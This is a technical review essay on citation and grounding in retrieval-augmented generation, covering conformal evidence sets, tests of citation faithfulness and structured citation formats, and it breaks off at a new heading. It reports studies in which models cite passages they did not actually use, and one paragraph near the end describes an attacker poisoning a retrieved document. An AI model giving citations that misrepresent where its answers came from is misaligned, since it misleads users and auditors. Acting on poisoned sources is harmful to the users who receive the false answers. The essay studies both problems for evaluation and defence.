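A program can check that every number in a claim occurs in the cited passage, but the result doesn't establish whether the passage supports the claim. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) gives the example of a claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by a certain date. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625, which supports the claim, and another gives 40,627, which contradicts it. Neither version contains 40,626, so the check would reject the claim in both cases. The same check would accept "at least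 three days a week", which reverses the remote-work rule.

Negative claims are difficult to check when a passage implies them without stating them. P2 requires approval for days beyond the weekly limit. Many readers would infer that this supports "A manager doesn't have to approve days within the limit", but a different rule might require approval for every remote day. A developer should decide how to treat such inferences and give human and automatic judges the same instructions.

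### A guarantee for a set of passages

Jenkins and Cardei start from the assumption that the judge is imperfect. Instead of accepting its verdict on each passage, they use its scores to select a set of passages that will usually include a supporting one. Their method applies conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from examples with known answers:

1. Collect n claims for which the supporting passages are already known.
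2. Have an NLI model estimate the probability p that each of these passages supports its claim, and calculate 1 − p. A low value means strong support.
3. For each claim, keep the lowest value among its supporting passages.
4. Sort these n values and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where α is the failure rate the developer will accept and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
5. For a new claim, return every retrieved passage whose value is at or below the threshold.

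With 99 claims and α = 0.10, k is 90. If the new claim comes from the same mix as the other 99, its lowest value is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order, so it falls at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time.

The method repeats these steps using the probability that a passage contradicts the claim, which produces a contradiction set. For claim 1, the support set would ideally contain P1, and the contradiction set would contain the old memo, P3. An employee could then see that the documents disagree, which checking P1 alone would not show.

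With α = 0.10, the support set will contain at least one passage that supports the claim in at least 90% of cases, averaged over claims. This holds only if the search found a supporting passage and the new claims are exchangeable with the earlier ones. Exchangeable means roughly that nothing but chance determined which claims came first. The method doesn't guarantee that the other passages in the set support the claim, or that the claim is true.

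On VitaminC, a dataset built from revisions of Wikipedia articles, 92.1% of the support sets contained a supporting passage. The sets held 3.26 passages on average, and fewer than half of those were supporting. The threshold was 0.918, so a passage needed an estimated support probability of only about 8% to enter the set. Such a set is useful as a shortlist for a human reviewer but would make a poor list of citations.

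The figure fell to 83.3% on FEVER, another fact-checking dataset, even with a threshold calculated from FEVER claims. When Jenkins and Cardei applied FEVER's threshold to VitaminC, the figure fell to 77.9%. A company would therefore need labelled examples from its own questions and documents, and new examples whenever the questions or documents changed.

They also tested the method on a complete system with 60 questions. The system's answers contained 194 claims, 170 of which were remarks about missing context. For 142 claims, the retrieved passages contained no evidence either way. The method should have abstained on all 142, but it never did. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which applies only when the evidence is there, but an employee asking about contractors would need to know that the evidence is missing. The method also scores each passage separately, so it isn't designed for claims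 that need two passages together.

### When a check fails

Software can retry, repair the citation, drop the claim or abstain. The best choice depends on which check failed:

| Failure | First response | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Output doesn't parse | Retry with the error message | Abstain |
| Unknown identifier | Retry with the list of valid labels | Drop the claim |
| Passage the employee may not see | Remove the passage and write a new answer | Abstain |
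| Quotation not in the passage | Look for it in the other passages | Retry or drop the claim |
| Passage doesn't support the claim | Look for one that does | Drop the claim |
| Claim has no citation | Look for a supporting passage | Drop or mark the claim |

Retrying is safest when the check is exact, because an output that passes has fixed the fault. With a fallible judge, each retry is another chance for a mistake. If a judge wrongly approves 10% of unsupported claims, its mistakes are independent, and the model writes a different unsupported claim each time, the chance that at least one of four attempts passes is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A low limit on retries is therefore sensible.

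Repair keeps the claim and changes its citation. For claim 1, the software can remove P4. In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) report that correcting citations after generation improved their retrieval product's overall accuracy metrics by a relative 15.46%, which would raise a score of 60 to about 69. They say the correction added little delay or cost.

Repair works less well when the model never used the passages. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory and then attached the closest passage to each sentence. On the ambiguous factual questions, the answers were almost as correct as those written from retrieved passages, but citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6%. Many correct sentences didn't resemble any retrieved passage.

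VeriCite instead discards claims that fail a check. After the model writes a first draft, TRUE checks whether each statement follows from its cited passages, and the software removes those that don't. The model then answers the question again from each useful passage separately. TRUE checks these statements too, and the software labels those that pass with the passage they came from. The model then combines all the approved statements into one answer and keeps their labels.

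Qian and colleagues measured the effect of the checks by switching them off. With Llama 3 8B on the ambiguous factual questions, citation F1 fell from 77.7 to 68.9, while correctness barely changed. Citation F1 also depended on the judge, and in a test on 200 questions it was 80.1 with TRUE, 79.2 with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and 73.0 when Llama judged its own output.

These results probably overstate how well TRUE works. ALCE's citation scores normally use the same model, so TRUE may have graded answers that it had already filtered. The final answer had a citation recall of only 81%, although every statement that went into it had passed a check. The model that combined the statements could have changed or added claims, and VeriCite doesn't check the result. A developer who copies this design should run the support check again on the final text.

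Dropping claims can also leave an answer incomplete. On a set of how and why questions, VeriCite improved citation F1 for all five models tested, but each model's correctness was lower than with a plain prompt. Deleting even one claim can make the remaining text unclear. Without claim 1, the employee would read that a manager must approve "any days beyond that limit" but wouldn't know the limit. If the deleted claim is an exception to a rule, the remaining answer may be worse than no answer.

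For the question about contractors, the software should drop claim 3 and tell the employee that it found no rule on contractors in the documents it searched. It shouldn't say that the company has no such rule, because the search may have missed one.

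## Does a supporting citation show where the answer came from?

A supporting citation lets a reader confirm the claim in the cited passage, but it doesn't show that the model got the claim there. The assistant may have remembered the three-day limit from training and cited P1 because it happened to give the same limit. The answer would still pass every check in the previous section.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the passage both supports the claim and helped cause it. They describe two testable consequences. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited passage, the model should change its statement or use other evidence. If someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

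### Adding irrelevant text

In December 2024, Wallat and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant text on Command R+, a Cohere model of 104 billion parameters trained to answer from documents. They ran a compressed version on Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, and gave it five passages per question. After each answer, they added a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked the question again.

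| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Relevant, but not cited before | 57% |
| Cited before for something else | 55% |
| Random | 12% |

These figures cover only cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. Wallat and colleagues' conclusion that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness is too strong, because 57% is the model's failure rate on inputs designed to mislead it. The rate for ordinary citations could be much lower. Command R+ can also cite several passages for one phrase, so it may have cited the altered passage as well as the original.

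Khan and Bhuyan point out another difficulty. In their version of this test, adding the phrase to the summary of a Batman cartoon moved a citation there from Heath Ledger's biography. The summary then contained the words of the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages could cite it simply because it was following instructions.

They also tested whether training a model to give correct answers makes its citations more faithful. They compared a 7-billion-parameter model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. On Natural Questions, the original model cited the altered passage for 14.0% of its claims, and the agents did so for 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%. No agent did significantly better than the original on any of the four datasets, although the study could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points. The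 result is unsurprising, since the reward did not depend on which passage an agent cited. The agents had to use five fixed passages, so they might behave differently when they run their own searches.

### Changing the fact

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed the fact in the passage and asked the question again. In the remote-work example, this would mean replacing "three" with "four" in P1. A model that then answers "four" has used the passage, and one that still answers "three" has probably relied on memory. The study tested six models with public weights, changing dates and other numbers in Wikipedia passages.

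| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited passages about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages. In one case, the altered passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model gave the correct year, 1037, and still cited two of those passages. In another, the model took a false release date for the first iPhone, 1967, from the altered passages.

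The share of claims from memory depends on how far the date is changed. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the new date was two to five years from the true one, and 16.3% when the gap was 120 to 200 years. A model may be right to reject an absurd date, so the smaller changes are the fairer test. Abbas and colleagues at first forgot to change the passage titles, so a model could still read the right year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this mistake cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

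A model that knows an answer won't necessarily rely on memory. Without passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of those. This is reassuring if answers are meant to come from the documents. However, the largest model in the study had only 14 billion parameters, and within the Qwen family, larger models tended to answer from memory more often.

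Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic judges of support did no better than chance at identifying claims the model made from memory. They attribute this to the model citing passages that agree with its answer from memory. That can happen in ordinary use, but in this experiment the researchers had removed the original value from every passage, so the cited passages contradicted the claims from memory. A good judge should have detected the contradiction, so the result is partly due to weak judges. When a passage does agree with the claim, even a perfect judge couldn't tell whether the claim came from memory, because the claim and the passage would be the same either way.

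### Looking inside the model

Researchers who can run a model themselves can look for evidence of an answer's source in the model's internal calculations. The models in these studies process text through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then transforms the information at each position. Roughly, attention draws information from the input, and the feed-forward networks supply what the model learned in training.

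In their study of when a model adds a citation marker, van Dort and Heuss used a method called activation patching. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once with a document that answered the question and once with an unrelated document, then copied selected internal values from one run into the other. If d is the score of the opening bracket minus the score of the full stop, the effect of copying a value from the relevant run is

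effect = (d after copying − d unrelated) / (d relevant − d unrelated)

An effect of 0 means that copying changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it fully restored the preference for citing.

In the question about the capital of Uganda, an early layer seems to mark "Uganda" when the name is in both the document and the question. Copying the internal values for "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. Middle layers then process this signal, and late layers turn it into a preference for the bracket. Disrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but no single head could restore much of it.

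The researchers could also control citations by strengthening or weakening these parts. Strengthening the parts that favour citing, by multiplying their output by 1.2, restored more than 90% of missing citations with little effect on the answers. Weakening the parts needed for citing removed nine of 13 unwanted citations. On 6,808 harder questions that required several documents, strengthening the same parts raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, which is still very low.

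If the remote-work assistant also relies on matching names when it decides whether to cite, it might cite the old memo as easily as the handbook, because both mention remote work. However, van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how much the answering and citing processes overlap.

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, tried to detect bad citations from four internal measurements, taken as the model writes the number of the source:

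- **Context alignment:** how closely the model's internal representation of the citation matches that of the source text it attends to.
- **First-token attention:** how much attention goes to the first token of the input, which the researchers believe helps the model combine information.
- **Parametric force:** the size of the feed-forward network's update, ‖f‖, where f is the update written as a list of numbers.
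- **Pathway alignment:** whether the updates from attention, a, and the feed-forward network point the same way, calculated as a·f / (‖a‖‖f‖). The result is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

Two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, wrote reports from up to 15 documents. A third, larger Llama model judged whether each cited document supported the statement citing it, and its judgements agreed fairly well with those of human assessors on a sample of 100. It labelled 93 of the 3-billion-parameter model's 301 citations and 107 of the 8-billion-parameter model's 572 as unsupported. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the four measurements.

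The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.737 on the larger model. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random unsupported citation as more suspicious than a random supported one, so guessing scores 0.5. An earlier method scored 0.536 with the same type of classifier. The new detector found 69% of the unsupported citations, but only 33% of its flags were correct. At those rates, it would flag about 220 of the 572 citations, and about 147 of those would be supported.

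Correct citations tended to come with stronger feed-forward updates, so signs of recall don't necessarily mean a citation is bad. Dassen and colleagues suggest that memory can help a model confirm what it reads. They also argue that the two pathways agree in smaller models but contribute separately in larger ones. That argument is less convincing because they compared only two models, and the result for the larger one depended on the classifier.

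The labels in FACTUM record whether the cited source supports the answer, which limits what the detector can show about where the answer came from. If a model produces "three" from memory and cites P1, which supports it, the judge labels the citation correct. Even a detector that matched the labels perfectly would therefore not flag it.

### Deleting a passage

The deletion test asks directly whether a passage mattered. Software removes the passage, runs the model again and measures how much less likely the original claim becomes. For P1, the change is

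change = ln p(claim with all passages) − ln p(claim without P1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the model gives "three days" a probability of 0.90 with all four passages. If the probability is still 0.85 without P1, the log-probability falls by only 0.06, so P1 hardly mattered. If it is 0.10 without P1, the log-probability falls by 2.20, so the model depended heavily on P1. Even then, the old memo may account for part of the drop, because without P1 the only limit left in the input is two days.

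A small change is harder to interpret. Suppose the software also retrieves P5, a staff FAQ that repeats the three-day rule:

| Passages removed | Probability of "three days" | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| P1 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| P5 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| P1 and P5 | 0.10 | 2.20 |

Deleting either passage alone makes both look unnecessary, even though the model needed at least one of them. A developer who deleted only P1 might wrongly conclude that the answer came from the model's memory.

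*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an answer also appears outside the locations listed in the answer key, using long documents with charts and tables. One question asked what share of voters had seen more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer key pointed to a chart on page 7, but the same percentage also appeared in the text of that page and twice on page 34. In one set of test questions, 19.5% had a copy of the answer outside the listed locations.

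The researchers hid the listed location and asked four models the questions again. When another copy was in the input, 76% to 94% of previously correct answers stayed correct, compared with only 20% to 53% when they hid every known copy. Each model's result is based on 25 to 32 questions, and a language model made the original annotations, though two people reviewed a sample. Still, the difference is large for all four models.

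Hiding every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on that fact being in the input, but not which copy the model read. Yuan and colleagues point out that if two regions contain the same fact, hiding either one or both can't show which one the model read. Testing every combination also takes a lot of computation, because there are 2ᵐ − 1 ways to delete one or more of m passages, which is 15 for four passages and more than a million for 20.

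A model's memory can hide a passage's influence, just as a second copy of the passage can. Abbas and colleagues tested how well deletion identified claims that came from memory and found AUCs of 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. ContextCite, which combines many random deletions, scored 0.51 on the one model they tested it on.

A better method was to remove all the passages and measure how the model's predictions for the disputed value changed. Its average AUC was 0.79. But this mostly shows whether the model already knew the value, not whether it used that knowledge. When Abbas and colleagues used the measurement to flag claims, fewer than half of each model's flags were right.

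### Citing before or after the claim

A schema can put the label before or after the claim. If the claim comes first, the model has already written "three days" when it chooses P1, so the label can't have influenced the claim. The passage could still have influenced it, because the model received the passage before writing anything. If the label comes first, it becomes part of the input for the claim and may steer the model towards that passage.

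Putting the citation label before the claim still doesn't prove where the claim came from. Suppose a model writes "three" and cites P1 80% of the time, and writes "two" and cites P3 the rest of the time. It could choose the label first and then the matching number, or the reverse, and both would produce the same pairs at the same rates. Even if the schema puts the label first, a model that is already likely to write "three" may choose P1 for that reason.

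A developer could test the label's influence on the claim by forcing a particular label. If the software inserts "P3" and the model then writes "two", the label affected the claim. If the model still writes "three", the label had little effect and the citation is wrong.

In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) built a system that chooses evidence before writing the answer. The model copies relevant words from the documents, groups them into a plan with one group per sentence, and writes each sentence from its group, which then serves as that sentence's citation. In the version that people evaluated, Google's Gemini planned and wrote the sentences in a single response. Slobodkin and colleagues compared it with an ordinary prompt that asked the model to cite whole documents as it wrote.

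| Task and method | Sentences fully supported | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, evidence first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Questions, ordinary prompt | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Summaries, evidence first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
| Summaries, ordinary prompt | 89.3% | 47 seconds |

Choosing evidence first improved support for answers to questions but reduced it for summaries. The citations were much shorter, which probably explains much of the time saved and may explain the lower support for summaries. About 42% of the unsupported sentences had partial support, and the missing details were often close to the selected words. The model still had access to the surrounding text while writing, so it could add details it hadn't selected.

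The results don't isolate the effect of order, because the two methods also differed in citation length and number of steps. A cleaner test would use the same passages and schema, and change only whether the label comes before or after the claim. Even then, support scores wouldn't show whether the passage led the model to make the claim.

A stronger design would give the model only the selected passages when it writes each claim. If it receives only P1, it can't take the claim from P2, P3 or P4. VeriCite similarly prompts the model to answer from each useful passage separately. Even with only P1, the model could ignore the passage and answer from memory. To test for this, the developer would need to change the fact in P1 and see whether the answer changes.

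### When does the cause matter?

An employee who wants to know how many days they may work remotely usually needs only a citation that supports the answer. If P1 is the current rule and sets the limit at three days, it confirms the answer even if the model didn't get the number from P1. People often cite sources they didn't learn from, too. A doctor may know the right dose of a drug from experience and then look up a guideline to cite, and the guideline is still good evidence for the dose.

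Wallat and colleagues worry that unfaithful citations encourage misplaced trust, especially in law and medicine, where sources can be hard to interpret. This concern is fair if readers treat a citation as an account of how the model reached its answer, but it matters less if they check the passage. However, a model that starts with an answer and then looks for passages that support it may ignore passages that contradict it. The reader then needs to search for contrary evidence, which would be just as useful if the cited passage had caused the answer.

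The source of the answer matters more to the people who run the system. Suppose the company raises the limit to four days and updates P1. If the assistant took its earlier answers from P1, it should now say "four". If it answered from memory, it may keep saying "three" and citing P1, even though its earlier citations were all correct. The company can check for this problem in advance by changing the number everywhere it appears in a test copy of the handbook, including titles and duplicate passages, and asking the question again.

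An auditor may also need to know whether a confidential document influenced an answer. A citation to a public document that supports the claim doesn't rule this out. The system's records can show whether the model received the confidential document. If the model didn't receive it, the document can't have influenced the answer through retrieval. If the model did, the auditor can remove the document from the input and run the model again, but a small change in the answer won't prove that the document had no influence.

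Finding a poisoned source raises the same problem. Suppose an attacker adds a false claim to P4 that extra remote days need no approval, and the assistant repeats it but cites P2. A support check should flag the citation because P2 contradicts the answer, but it won't identify P4 as the cause. Removing P2 wouldn't fix the answer, but removing P4 probably would. If the attacker had also added the claim to P3, the developer might have to remove both P3 and P4 before the answer changed.

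## Do structured citations make answers stick more closely to their sources?

A developer may not need to know which passage produced a claim, as long as the retrieved passages support everything in the answer. Structured citations might help the model attach better citations to claims it would have made anyway, or they might help it make better-supported claims. Many published scores combine these effects.

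Suppose the remote-work assistant writes ten claims. The retrieved passages support eight of them, and the assistant cites the right passage for five of those eight. Groundedness is 80% and citation recall is 50%. With a new citation format, the model might cite the right passage for all eight, which would raise recall to 80% without changing a word of the answer. Alternatively, the new format might lead the model to leave out the two unsupported claims. Groundedness would then rise to 100%, but recall would rise only to 5/8, or 62.5%. In general:

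citation recall = groundedness × share of supported claims with sufficient citations

An employee who never opens a source gains nothing from the first change, but gets a more reliable answer from the second.

### Three ways to get the same citation

FullCite, which Yeginbergen and colleagues published in June 2026, asks the model to follow every claim with a document identifier and a verbatim quotation. They compared three strategies:

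- **Prompt-based:** The prompt describes the format, and the software accepts whatever the model writes.
- **Constrained:** The software restricts the model's tokens to valid identifiers and to words from the cited document.
- **Post-hoc:** The model writes freely, and the software then replaces each inexact quotation with the most similar stretch of the cited document.

The experiments tested two models with public weights, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on three sets of questions. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions with an average of 1.6 documents each, BioASQ has biomedical questions with five documents each, and ExpertQA has questions from 32 fields with an average of 3.25 documents each.

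The table gives two scores for each combination. Document F1 compares the documents the model cited with those in an answer key, and snippet F1 compares the words it quoted with the quotations in the key.

| Questions | Model | Prompt-based | Constrained | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Qwen | 33.87 / 12.80 | 74.59 / 55.11 | 80.98 / 61.87 |
| ASQA | Gemma | 18.16 / 12.42 | 39.43 / 29.99 | 53.17 / 41.80 |
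| BioASQ | Qwen | 58.08 / 6.18 | 43.37 / 17.35 | 49.25 / 24.23 |
| BioASQ | Gemma | 36.57 / 28.84 | 38.91 / 20.76 | 43.37 / 20.90 |
| ExpertQA | Qwen | 56.42 / 5.56 | 65.80 / 27.23 | 53.92 / 28.44 |
| ExpertQA | Gemma | 42.15 / 16.01 | 56.06 / 27.34 | 44.18 / 30.13 |

Both structured strategies raised both scores substantially on ASQA, but results on BioASQ were mixed. With constrained decoding, Qwen chose worse documents but better quotations, while Gemma chose better documents but worse quotations. Yeginbergen and colleagues write that both strategies improve the identification of evidence, but Gemma's snippet F1 on BioASQ fell by about eight points under each. They also write that the models "reliably identify relevant documents", which is hard to reconcile with a document F1 of 18.16.

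Neither score takes the claims into account. The same baseline had the best document F1 on both ASQA (93.74) and ExpertQA (82.50). In that baseline, Gemma wrote an answer first, and a search program then looked for matching sentences in the documents. Gemma didn't choose any of those citations, so these scores aren't evidence that citing kept its answers close to the documents.

Document F1 also rewards a model for citing many documents. If the answer key lists all five BioASQ documents, an answer that cites two of them scores 57 and one that cites a single document scores 33, even if every citation fully supports its claim. Qwen's drop on BioASQ may be partly due to citing fewer documents.

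### What else changed in FullCite

The constrained and post-hoc strategies allowed up to three retries when the output was invalid, and the prompt-based one allowed none. The post-hoc strategy's software corrects the quotation but never the document identifier, so the correction can't explain why Qwen's document F1 on ASQA rose from 33.87 to 80.98. Retries and refusals are more likely explanations.

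If every retry failed, the software returned "Cannot answer using provided documents." On ASQA, the prompt-based strategy gave this or another refusal for 0.2% of questions, the post-hoc one for 41.7% and the constrained one for 56.6%. The scores probably leave out many of these questions. If the 56.6% is an average for both models and each refusal counted as zero, the constrained strategy's average document F1 could be at most 43.4, but it was 57.0. The structured strategies may therefore owe part of their lead to being scored on easier questions.

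The constrained strategy isn't a pure test of masking either. In one example from Yeginbergen and colleagues, a model changes a word while copying a sentence about inclusive classrooms. They explain that the constrained version would have rejected this output and restarted the answer at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. A mask would have blocked the first token that departed from the source and let the model continue.

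The answer keys are another weakness. People marked the supporting quotations in BioASQ, but GPT-5.4-mini extracted those for ASQA and ExpertQA, and the researchers reviewed them. The researchers also discarded about 850 examples whose documents didn't state the evidence explicitly. When they tried the same extraction on BioASQ, the extracted quotations matched the human ones well, with a word-overlap F1 of 85%. The keys are therefore reasonable, but a model still loses points if it quotes a different sentence with the same information.

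Finally, both models are small. Enforcement may have less effect on models that already follow the format, as the newest OpenAI models usually did in Verma's tests.

### Do FullCite's citations support the claims?

Yeginbergen and colleagues also measured how similar each quotation was to its claim, using a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them. On ASQA, constrained decoding lowered this score from 56.55 to 51.60 for Qwen but raised it from 63.56 to 72.16 for Gemma. Similarity is a poor measure of support, since a claim can share nearly all its words with a source and still reverse its meaning. Yeginbergen and colleagues add that a model that writes the claim and quotation together will probably make them similar whether or not the source supports the claim.

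They therefore asked GPT-5.4 to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each quotation supported its claim. Average ratings were high for all three strategies, and highest for post-hoc. This suggests that the citations models gave under the plain prompt were often already good, and that the structured strategies mainly increased the number of citations. Two of the researchers also rated 50 examples, but all 50 came from Gemma with the post-hoc strategy, so people never compared the strategies. Where the researchers' ratings differed from each other or from GPT-5.4's, most were one point apart.

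Structured citations didn't change which documents the models preferred. On BioASQ, 81.8% of citations under the plain prompt went to the first two of the five documents, compared with 83.9% under constrained decoding and 82.3% under the post-hoc strategy. An even spread would put 40% there. Yeginbergen and colleagues attribute this preference to models' known tendency to overlook the middle of a long input. Another explanation might be that the first documents were the most useful. Shuffling the documents would show which explanation is right.

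Models cited sources more often on yes-or-no questions when their output was structured. With constrained decoding, the citation rate for these questions rose from 35.6% with the plain prompt to 90.4% on BioASQ, and from 52.5% to 73.4% on ExpertQA. However, the F1 score for the yes-or-no answers fell from 81.77 to 63.88 on BioASQ and from 60.68 to 38.52 on ExpertQA. Yeginbergen and colleagues call the plain prompt's advantage an artefact of missing citations. I don't find this convincing, because a yes-or-no answer is right or wrong whether or not it cites a source.

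### What counts as a hallucination?

In *Guided Decoding and Its Critical Role in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Uğur, Yılmaz and colleagues (2025) report very low hallucination rates for constrained decoding. They tested the engines Outlines, XGrammar and LM Format Enforcer with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B on Turkish legal documents, using identifiers such as `344.0321.DOR.2021_1630505603_page_623`. The models saw zero, one or two worked examples before each question.

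Their evaluation code extracts the identifiers from an answer and compares them with a list of true ones. An answer counts as a hallucination if it contains any identifier not on the list, and as a success if it contains at least one correct identifier and no wrong ones. The code never checks the sentences, so an assistant could write that staff may work remotely seven days a week, cite P1 and count as a success.

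It is also unclear whether the list of true identifiers contains every document the model received or only the ones that answer the question. If it contains every document, a hallucination is an invented label, which a mask with a fixed list of labels would make impossible. If it contains only the ones that answer the question, a hallucination could be the label of a real document that the model should not have cited.

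With no worked examples, the reported error rates were 0.49% to 0.65% for Qwen and 3.06% to 3.20% for Llama. With two examples, they were 0.12% to 0.30% for Qwen and 0.06% to 0.48% for Llama. These are probably shares of references rather than answers. The two-example test had 250 samples, so one bad answer would be 0.4%, and some of the reported rates are lower than that. The test had 1,622 references, so one wrong reference would be 0.06%, which matches the lowest rate.

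Newmind AI's *Guided Decoding and Its Critical Role in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a blog post about the same study, makes the results harder to interpret. It describes the hallucination rate as the share of outputs with "factual errors", which the code doesn't measure. It also gives rates of 100% for Outlines and 99.3% for XGrammar without examples, although its own table has no rate above 3.2%.

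Even if the low rates are accurate, they don't show that constrained decoding helped, because Uğur and colleagues didn't test the models without it. The study can help a developer choose between engines or decide whether to include an example in the prompt. In these tests, the number of examples generally mattered more than the engine.

### A prompt against a schema

*Sentence-grounded citations beat prompted citations on ALCE* offers a more direct comparison. It is a self-published post by the developer of verifiable-rag, a Python library for retrieval-grounded answers, and has not been peer reviewed. The developer had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer questions from ALCE, the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, in two ways. In one, the prompt asked for one citation per sentence. In the other, a schema required a list of sentences with one to three citations each. Both used the same search system and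 the five best passages.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same answers. The questions came from two sets, ASQA and QAMPARI. QAMPARI questions have lists of names or things as answers. The changes in F1 for Haiku are calculated from the recall and precision in the post.

| Questions | Judge | Recall: prompt → schema | Precision: prompt → schema | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
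| ASQA | Sonnet | 88.2 → 95.3 | 88.2 → 88.5 | +3.6 |
| ASQA | Haiku | 93.4 → 96.9 | 93.4 → 89.3 | −0.5 |
| QAMPARI | Sonnet | 90.4 → 95.2 | 90.1 → 90.6 | +2.7 |
| QAMPARI | Haiku | 93.3 → 96.0 | 93.0 → 91.1 | +0.3 |

The developer claims that F1 rose by 4 to 7 points under both judges. None of the F1 changes is that large, although recall rose by 7.1 and 4.8 points under Sonnet. Under Haiku, F1 barely moved because the extra citations lowered precision. The post doesn't give the number of questions, so readers can't judge how much of these differences is due to chance.

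The schema also changed the number of citations allowed, which could affect recall because the developer counted a claim as passing if at least one of its citations supported it. If each citation has an 88% chance of supporting its claim, recall is 88% with one citation per claim and 98.6% (1 − 0.12²) with two independent ones. Real citations wouldn't be independent, but the model could still gain several points by citing more. This could also explain why the two judges' scores were closer together under the schema, which the developer considers the most interesting result. When a claim has several citations, the judges can disagree about one of them and still both pass the claim.

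A second post, verifiable-rag's *Five levers, one ceiling*, compares the citations with an answer key. The questions came from LitQA2, a set of 199 multiple-choice questions about biomedical papers. On 29 of them, the schema raised the number of correct answers from 26 to 28, but citation precision fell from 82.8% to 67.2%. Recall hardly changed, from 47.2% to 48.4%. On all 199 questions, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.5%, or one more correct answer.

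The developer recommends the schema as the default and reserves the plain prompt for audits that need high precision. The advice for audits seems sensible, but one extra correct answer in 199 is weak evidence for the default. In the ALCE test, the judges looked only at cited passages. Recall could rise because the model cited a better passage for the same claim, so even a large, reliable gain wouldn't show that the claims themselves had improved.

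### Choosing the sentence before the claim

A format is more likely to change the claims if it makes the model select its evidence first. *Ground Every Sentence* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents ReClaim, in which the model copies one or more sentences from the passages, writes a claim based on them, and then repeats both steps. A mask keeps the copies exact, as in the quotation method of Signé and colleagues, but ReClaim also requires the model to finish every sentence it starts to copy.

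One version uses two separately trained models. The first reads the question and all the passages and selects the sentences. The second receives only those sentences and the answer so far, and writes the claim. In the remote-work example, the first model might select the three-day rule from P1, and the second would not receive the old memo.

To train these models, Xia and colleagues collected about 13,000 answers. A much larger Llama model split each answer into clauses and found the smallest set of source sentences that supported each one. An NLI model then removed weak matches. The researchers report a citation accuracy of about 90%, but that figure reflects the training as well as the format.

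They also tried the format on untrained models, with three worked examples in the prompt. The table compares this with an ordinary ALCE prompt, which asks the model to cite whole passages as it writes. Support is the percentage of sentences fully supported by their citations, as judged by an NLI model. Correctness is the percentage of expected short answers or key claims that appear in the answer. ELI5 is a set of how and why questions.

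| Model | Questions | Support: ordinary → ReClaim | Correctness: ordinary → ReClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | ASQA | 54.7 → 77.7 | 55.2 → 50.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | ELI5 | 42.8 → 78.3 | 20.5 → 17.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | ExpertQA | 51.4 → 79.8 | 20.2 → 12.6 |
| ChatGPT | ASQA | 74.5 → 72.5 | 48.9 → 52.6 |
| ChatGPT | ELI5 | 57.8 → 68.6 | 21.3 → 17.8 |
| ChatGPT | ExpertQA | 66.7 → 72.7 | 20.5 → 14.1 |

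Support rose in five of the six cases, and correctness fell in the same five. A model that stays close to a few selected sentences may make fewer unsupported claims but also leave out more of what the reader needs. The difference in citation size complicates the comparison, because checking a claim against one sentence may be easier for an NLI model than checking it against a whole passage.

Yeginbergen and colleagues used ReClaim as a baseline. With Qwen, it chose better quotations than constrained FullCite on all three question sets, including a snippet F1 of 43.96 against 17.35 on BioASQ. With Gemma, it did so only on ASQA. Yeginbergen and colleagues describe ReClaim as writing the claim before finding the evidence, but Xia and colleagues describe the opposite order. If the baseline also ran in that reversed order, it was a different method from the one Xia and colleagues describe.

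### Planning the whole answer first

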